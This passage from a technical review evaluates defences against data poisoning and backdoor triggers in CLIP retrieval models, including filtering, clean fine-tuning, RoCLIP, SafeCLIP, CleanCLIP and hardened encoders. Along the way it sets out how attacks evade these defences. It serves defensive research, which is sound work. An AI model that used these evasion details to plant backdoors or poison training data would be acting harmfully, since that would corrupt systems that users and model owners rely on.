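| Poisoned, no defence | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| Trained after filtering | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 49.6 |
| Poisoned, then five passes over clean data | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 41.7 |
| Original CLIP | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 47.9 |

Both defences return the aeroplane images to roughly the rankings they had before the attack. With the filter, 2 of the 125 sheep captions had an aeroplane image in the first ten results, compared with 117 without a defence.

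### Removing pairs that don't match

The filter removes training pairs whose captions don't fit their pictures. A second CLIP model, with a different image encoder from the one under attack, calculates the cosine distance between the image and caption of every pair. The distances were centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues discarded every pair above 0.80 and fine-tuned on the rest. In ordinary searches, the correct photograph still appeared in the first ten results for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for the clean model.

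They suggest that the owner choose the threshold by labelling a random sample of pairs by hand. But at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs contains less than one poisoned pair on average, so the owner would learn what clean pairs look like but not where the poisoned ones lie. The owner could find that out with little effort by shuffling some captions to create artificial mismatches. *Better Safe than Sorry* objects that the right threshold varies between attacks and is hard to work out in advance.

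The second CLIP model must also be clean. In their work on RoCLIP, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried the filter without a separate model. They trained CLIP from scratch on a million pairs from CC3M and, after one pass, used that same model to score the pairs. They chose the threshold knowing which pairs were poisoned, which a real owner couldn't do. Removing 75% of the poison also removed many of the clean pairs: 15.7% at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.005%, 44.3% at 0.01%, and 98.3% at 0.1%.

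They then trained models on the two filtered datasets that had lost the least clean data. The attack on single photographs still succeeded more than half the time (58.3% in the paper's table, 53.84% in its text), down from 93.75%. A model that has already trained on the false pairs is bad at detecting them. An owner who uses a downloaded public model for scoring faces a similar but smaller risk, since public models can be poisoned too.

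Attackers can also avoid mismatches between pictures and captions. Bansal and colleagues tested an attack that puts a trigger on 1,500 pictures whose real captions mention bananas and leaves the captions alone. Adding the trigger to other pictures then made the model label them "banana" 83.6% of the time. A distance filter finds no mismatch because every caption is true. However, this attack wouldn't redirect an ordinary typed search for sheep, because the query doesn't include an image trigger.

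### What does filtering cost?

Yang and colleagues don't report how many clean pairs their filter removed. A rough estimate is possible if the distances for clean and poisoned pairs each follow a bell curve with the same spread. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold of 0.80 would discard about 7,700 of the 161,400 clean pairs and leave 6 of the 125 poisoned ones. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would discard about 25,600 clean pairs and leave 20 poisoned ones.

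Losing that much data matters little when fine-tuning a model that has already learned from 400 million pairs, but it matters more when training from scratch. In the RoCLIP experiment, discarding 15.7% of the clean pairs lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 27.9% when the model classified pictures by comparing them with captions, and discarding 23.3% lowered it to 24.0%. A classifier trained on the image vectors lost less than one percentage point. The lost pairs therefore seem to have weakened the match between images and text, which search depends on, more than the image encoder. These appear to be single runs, and none measured retrieval.

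Some of the discarded "clean" pairs have captions that don't match their images, and removing them may improve the model. The filter can't distinguish these from pairs with unusual but correct captions.

### Training again on clean data

For the second defence, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on Visual Genome, which they assumed to be clean. Hit@10 for the sheep captions fell from 0.936 to 0.032 within 50 steps of 128 pairs each, or 6,400 pairs in total.

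RoCLIP's designers say this defence needs a clean dataset as large as the fine-tuning data, which makes it impractical for protecting a model trained from scratch. The 50-step result weakens that objection for fine-tuned models, since a small team could check 6,400 pairs by hand. It doesn't show that 6,400 pairs would repair a model that learned the false link during its original training.

The results also depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. The results above used a rate of 0.00001. At 0.001, an aeroplane still appeared in the first ten results for 47% of the sheep captions after five passes, even though the highest-ranked aeroplane was at position 89 on average. Apparently some captions stayed redirected, while for others the aeroplanes fell far down the rankings.

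At the lower rate, Hit@10 for ordinary text-to-image searches fell by 1.7 percentage points on Flickr-PASCAL. It rose by 10.9 points on COCO, but that gain is probably misleading. Visual Genome takes its photographs from COCO, so the model may have trained on some of the test pictures.

Bansal and colleagues had much less success with plain fine-tuning. They took models with backdoors triggered by images and fine-tuned them on 100,000 clean pairs with the usual contrastive loss. The four attacks they tried still succeeded 70% to 99.8% of the time.

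The two results may differ because of what the clean data contains. Visual Genome pairs pictures of sheep with captions about sheep, which directly contradict the false link. A clean dataset has no pictures with the attacker's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the link between the trigger and bananas. This would also explain why the backdoor in *BadCLIP++* survived further training on clean COCO data. The experiments also differ in how the models were poisoned. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on poisoned data, while the sheep attack changed a model that could already recognise sheep.

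### RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP

Three more elaborate defences aim to break false links without using a separate clean model to judge the pairs. All three papers measured success by classification, so they don't directly show how the defences affect search results.

**RoCLIP** changes the training. It keeps a pool of caption vectors, about 2% as many as the dataset has pairs, and replaces the oldest with new ones as training proceeds. In every third pass over the data, it moves each image's vector towards the closest caption vector in the pool instead of towards that of its listed caption. If the dataset pairs an aeroplane photo with a caption about lambs, the closest caption in the pool probably isn't about lambs, so training doesn't reinforce the false pair. The other passes use the listed captions. In all passes, RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images, and deletes,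 swaps or replaces words in the captions.

In its designers' main test, RoCLIP cut the success of attacks on single photographs from 15 of 16 to 2 of 16. Part of the benefit comes from altering the images and captions, which alone reduced the success rate from 75% to 12.5% in a smaller test. Adding the pool reduced it to zero.

RoCLIP also reduces accuracy. When *Better Safe than Sorry* ran it on CC3M with the pool in use every second pass, a setting meant for heavier poisoning, caption-based classification lost an average of 9.7 percentage points across ten datasets.

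**SafeCLIP**, the defence proposed in that paper, tries to keep the poison out of the contrastive loss. It works in five steps:

1. It trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone, for five passes. An aeroplane photo settles near other aeroplanes, and a lamb caption near other captions about lambs.
2. It applies the normal contrastive loss once to every pair, at a very low learning rate.
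3. It measures the similarity of each pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set.
4. It trains on the safe pairs with the contrastive loss. It still uses the remaining images and captions, but separately.
5. After each pass it scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

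SafeCLIP's first safe set was small, with 11.4% of the million CC3M pairs, 10.3% of COCO and 7.2% of Visual Genome. Raising the required probability to 95% cut COCO's share to 0.7% and left almost none of Visual Genome. Lowering it to 50% admitted 45% of the CC3M pairs but raised the poisoning rate in the safe set about 17-fold.

Unlike a one-off filter, SafeCLIP lets excluded clean pairs back in later. After 64 passes, the safe set contained about 80% of the data. The SafeCLIP paper reports accuracy close to that of ordinary CLIP, with about 30% more training time. It also reports no successful attacks on single photographs at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but at 0.5% the first steps could no longer separate most of the poison. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that SafeCLIP puts more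 than 70% of the clean data in the risky set at that higher rate. SafeCLIP initially excludes even more at lower rates, so this figure matters less than how much poison enters the safe set as it grows.

**CleanCLIP** repairs a model after training. Bansal and colleagues fine-tune it on 100,000 clean pairs, but add a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

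The new term, L<sub>SS</sub>, compares images only with images and captions only with captions. It pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself and away from the other images in the batch, and does the same for captions. The weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the balance between the two terms.

CleanCLIP aims to make an image's position in the embedding space depend on what the image shows. In a poisoned model, the average similarity between a picture and the same picture with a trigger was only 0.19, because the trigger largely determined the position. The similarity was 0.80 in a clean model and about 0.72 in the poisoned model after CleanCLIP.

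Both terms are needed. The new term alone cut the attacks' success rate below 1%, but accuracy fell from about 19% to between 11% and 13%. With both terms, accuracy stayed at 18% to 19%, and the attacks succeeded 0.1% to 11% of the time. More clean data can help a lot. An attack using a visible patch still succeeded 50% of the time after training on 50,000 clean pairs, but only 10% of the time after training on 100,000.

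### Testing the defences on better captions

Yao and colleagues ran all three defences against ToxicTextCLIP, their attack that uses carefully chosen and generated captions. The table gives the results on CC3M in per cent, with the earlier baselines in brackets. The baseline is Yang and colleagues' method for single photographs, and random captions for triggers.

| Defence | One photo, wrong label | Word, Hit@1 | Word, Hit@10 | Sentence, Hit@1 | Sentence, Hit@10 |
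|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83 (62.50) | 92.66 (72.13) | 100 (98.44) | 98.68 (64.41) | 100 (96.05) |
| RoCLIP | 70.83 (33.33) | 48.21 (37.85) | 97.74 (94.73) | 91.15 (57.82) | 99.62 (96.42) |
| SafeCLIP | 64.17 (25.00) | 29.72 (13.63) | 67.73 (37.16) | 60.96 (20.17) | 82.53 (45.69) |
| CleanCLIP | 75.00 (45.83) | 90.66 (66.65) | 99.44 (97.55) | 86.63 (56.29) | 100 (95.48) |

Only the trigger columns measure retrieval. RoCLIP and CleanCLIP barely changed the first ten results, which still included one of the attacker's boats for at least 94% of triggered queries, even with the simpler captions. SafeCLIP did best but was far from restoring the rankings. With it, a boat still came first for at least 13.63% of these queries, compared with 0.38% for a clean model.

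The single-photograph results don't show that better captions are harder to defend against. RoCLIP stopped the older attack on 7 of the 24 photographs and the newer one, ToxicTextCLIP, on 6. CleanCLIP stopped the older attack on 4 and ToxicTextCLIP on 5. ToxicTextCLIP keeps its lead mainly because it starts with more successes. The SafeCLIP figure of 64.17% must be wrong, since no whole number of photographs out of 24 gives that percentage. It could be a misprint for 54.17%, which is 13 of 24.

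In tests by Yao and colleagues, the older attack succeeded on 8 of 24 photographs against RoCLIP and 6 of 24 against SafeCLIP. The defences' designers had reported 2 of 16 for RoCLIP and 0 of 16 for SafeCLIP. With so few photographs, chance could explain the RoCLIP gap, and the SafeCLIP gap is borderline. Yao and colleagues trained for only ten passes, whereas the designers used 24 for RoCLIP and 48 for SafeCLIP. Shorter training doesn't obviously explain RoCLIP's weaker result, because its designers found that more passes make a model easier to poison.

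RoCLIP weakened the trigger word "zx" much more than the trigger sentence, while CleanCLIP did the opposite. Both patterns also hold for the simpler captions and for the YFCC dataset. RoCLIP may be more effective against the word because its random deletions and replacements can remove a single word completely but usually leave most of a sentence. CleanCLIP may be less effective against "zx" because the word hardly ever occurs in clean captions, so fine-tuning has little effect on what the model has learned about it. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the sentence attack also used more poison.

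Yao and colleagues tried one defence that checks only the captions, ONION, which is designed to catch text triggers. It detected about 3.2% of the samples poisoned with the trigger sentence "Please return high-quality results." This is unsurprising, since the sentence is normal English. They don't give a figure for the trigger "zx", which should be much easier to spot.

### Does the distance filter catch the newer captions?

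Yao and colleagues left Yang and colleagues' distance filter out of their comparison. But Li and colleagues tested a filter of this kind in the *TraceGuard* experiments described earlier, and it flagged about 94% of the poisoned pairs and 4.1% of the clean ones.

To pass the filter, a caption would have to fit both the attacker's picture and the queried concept, which would probably make it worse at redirecting searches. The newer captions mostly failed, so filtering with a separate clean model looks like the sensible first step. An owner would need something like SafeCLIP if most of them had passed.

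This defence may not be enough by itself. If the same share of the poison had slipped through in Yao and colleagues' main experiments, about 6 of the 100 pairs with the trigger word would have remained, and about 16 of the 250 with the trigger sentence. Both numbers are well below the 50 to 75 samples they needed for a strong attack on CC3M. For a single photograph, about 2 of the 35 captions would have remained. Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with only three pairs, so a few photographs might still get the wrong label.

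The filter would also have discarded about 41,000 clean pairs out of a million. Even if all 24 photographs had been attacked at once, about 98% of the discarded pairs would have been clean, so recovering the clean ones by hand would be slow.

### Protecting the searched collection

None of these training defences stops an attacker who adds an altered picture to the collection that a clean model searches. Lazzaro and colleagues tested two defences against Collisio, their attack that uses one slightly altered picture.

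The first defence compresses the pictures in the collection as JPEG files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and with it some of the small pixel changes that the attack depends on. The collection's owner can compress every upload without retraining anything. Stronger compression removes more of these changes, but also more detail from genuine pictures. An attacker who expects compression can look for changes that survive it.

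The second defence replaces the image encoder with one that reacts less to small pixel changes. Lazzaro and colleagues used FARE2 and FARE4, two versions of CLIP trained further to resist changes of up to 2 and 4 steps, respectively, in each colour value. This training shrinks the rates *g<sub>i</sub>* in the earlier formula for the effect of an altered picture, so the same number of steps moves the picture's vector less.

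Lazzaro and colleagues report that these defences can substantially reduce Collisio's success, even when the attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps. They also describe a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Both FARE models use a larger image encoder than the CLIP models in the main Collisio tests, which could hide some of the loss of accuracy in ordinary retrieval, so an owner should compare a hardened encoder with an ordinary CLIP model of the same size.

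A general hub is easier to find because it appears in nearly every search. The owner can run thousands of unrelated queries and count how often each picture comes first, which would reveal the hub at once. Counting works less well against a hub made for one word, which rarely appears in other searches, and should work even less well against a Collisio picture aimed at a single scene.

Compression and a hardened encoder probably won't help against edited pictures such as those in *Vis-Poison*, because these don't depend on fooling the encoder. The owner has to check whether the picture is true, or at least where it came from.
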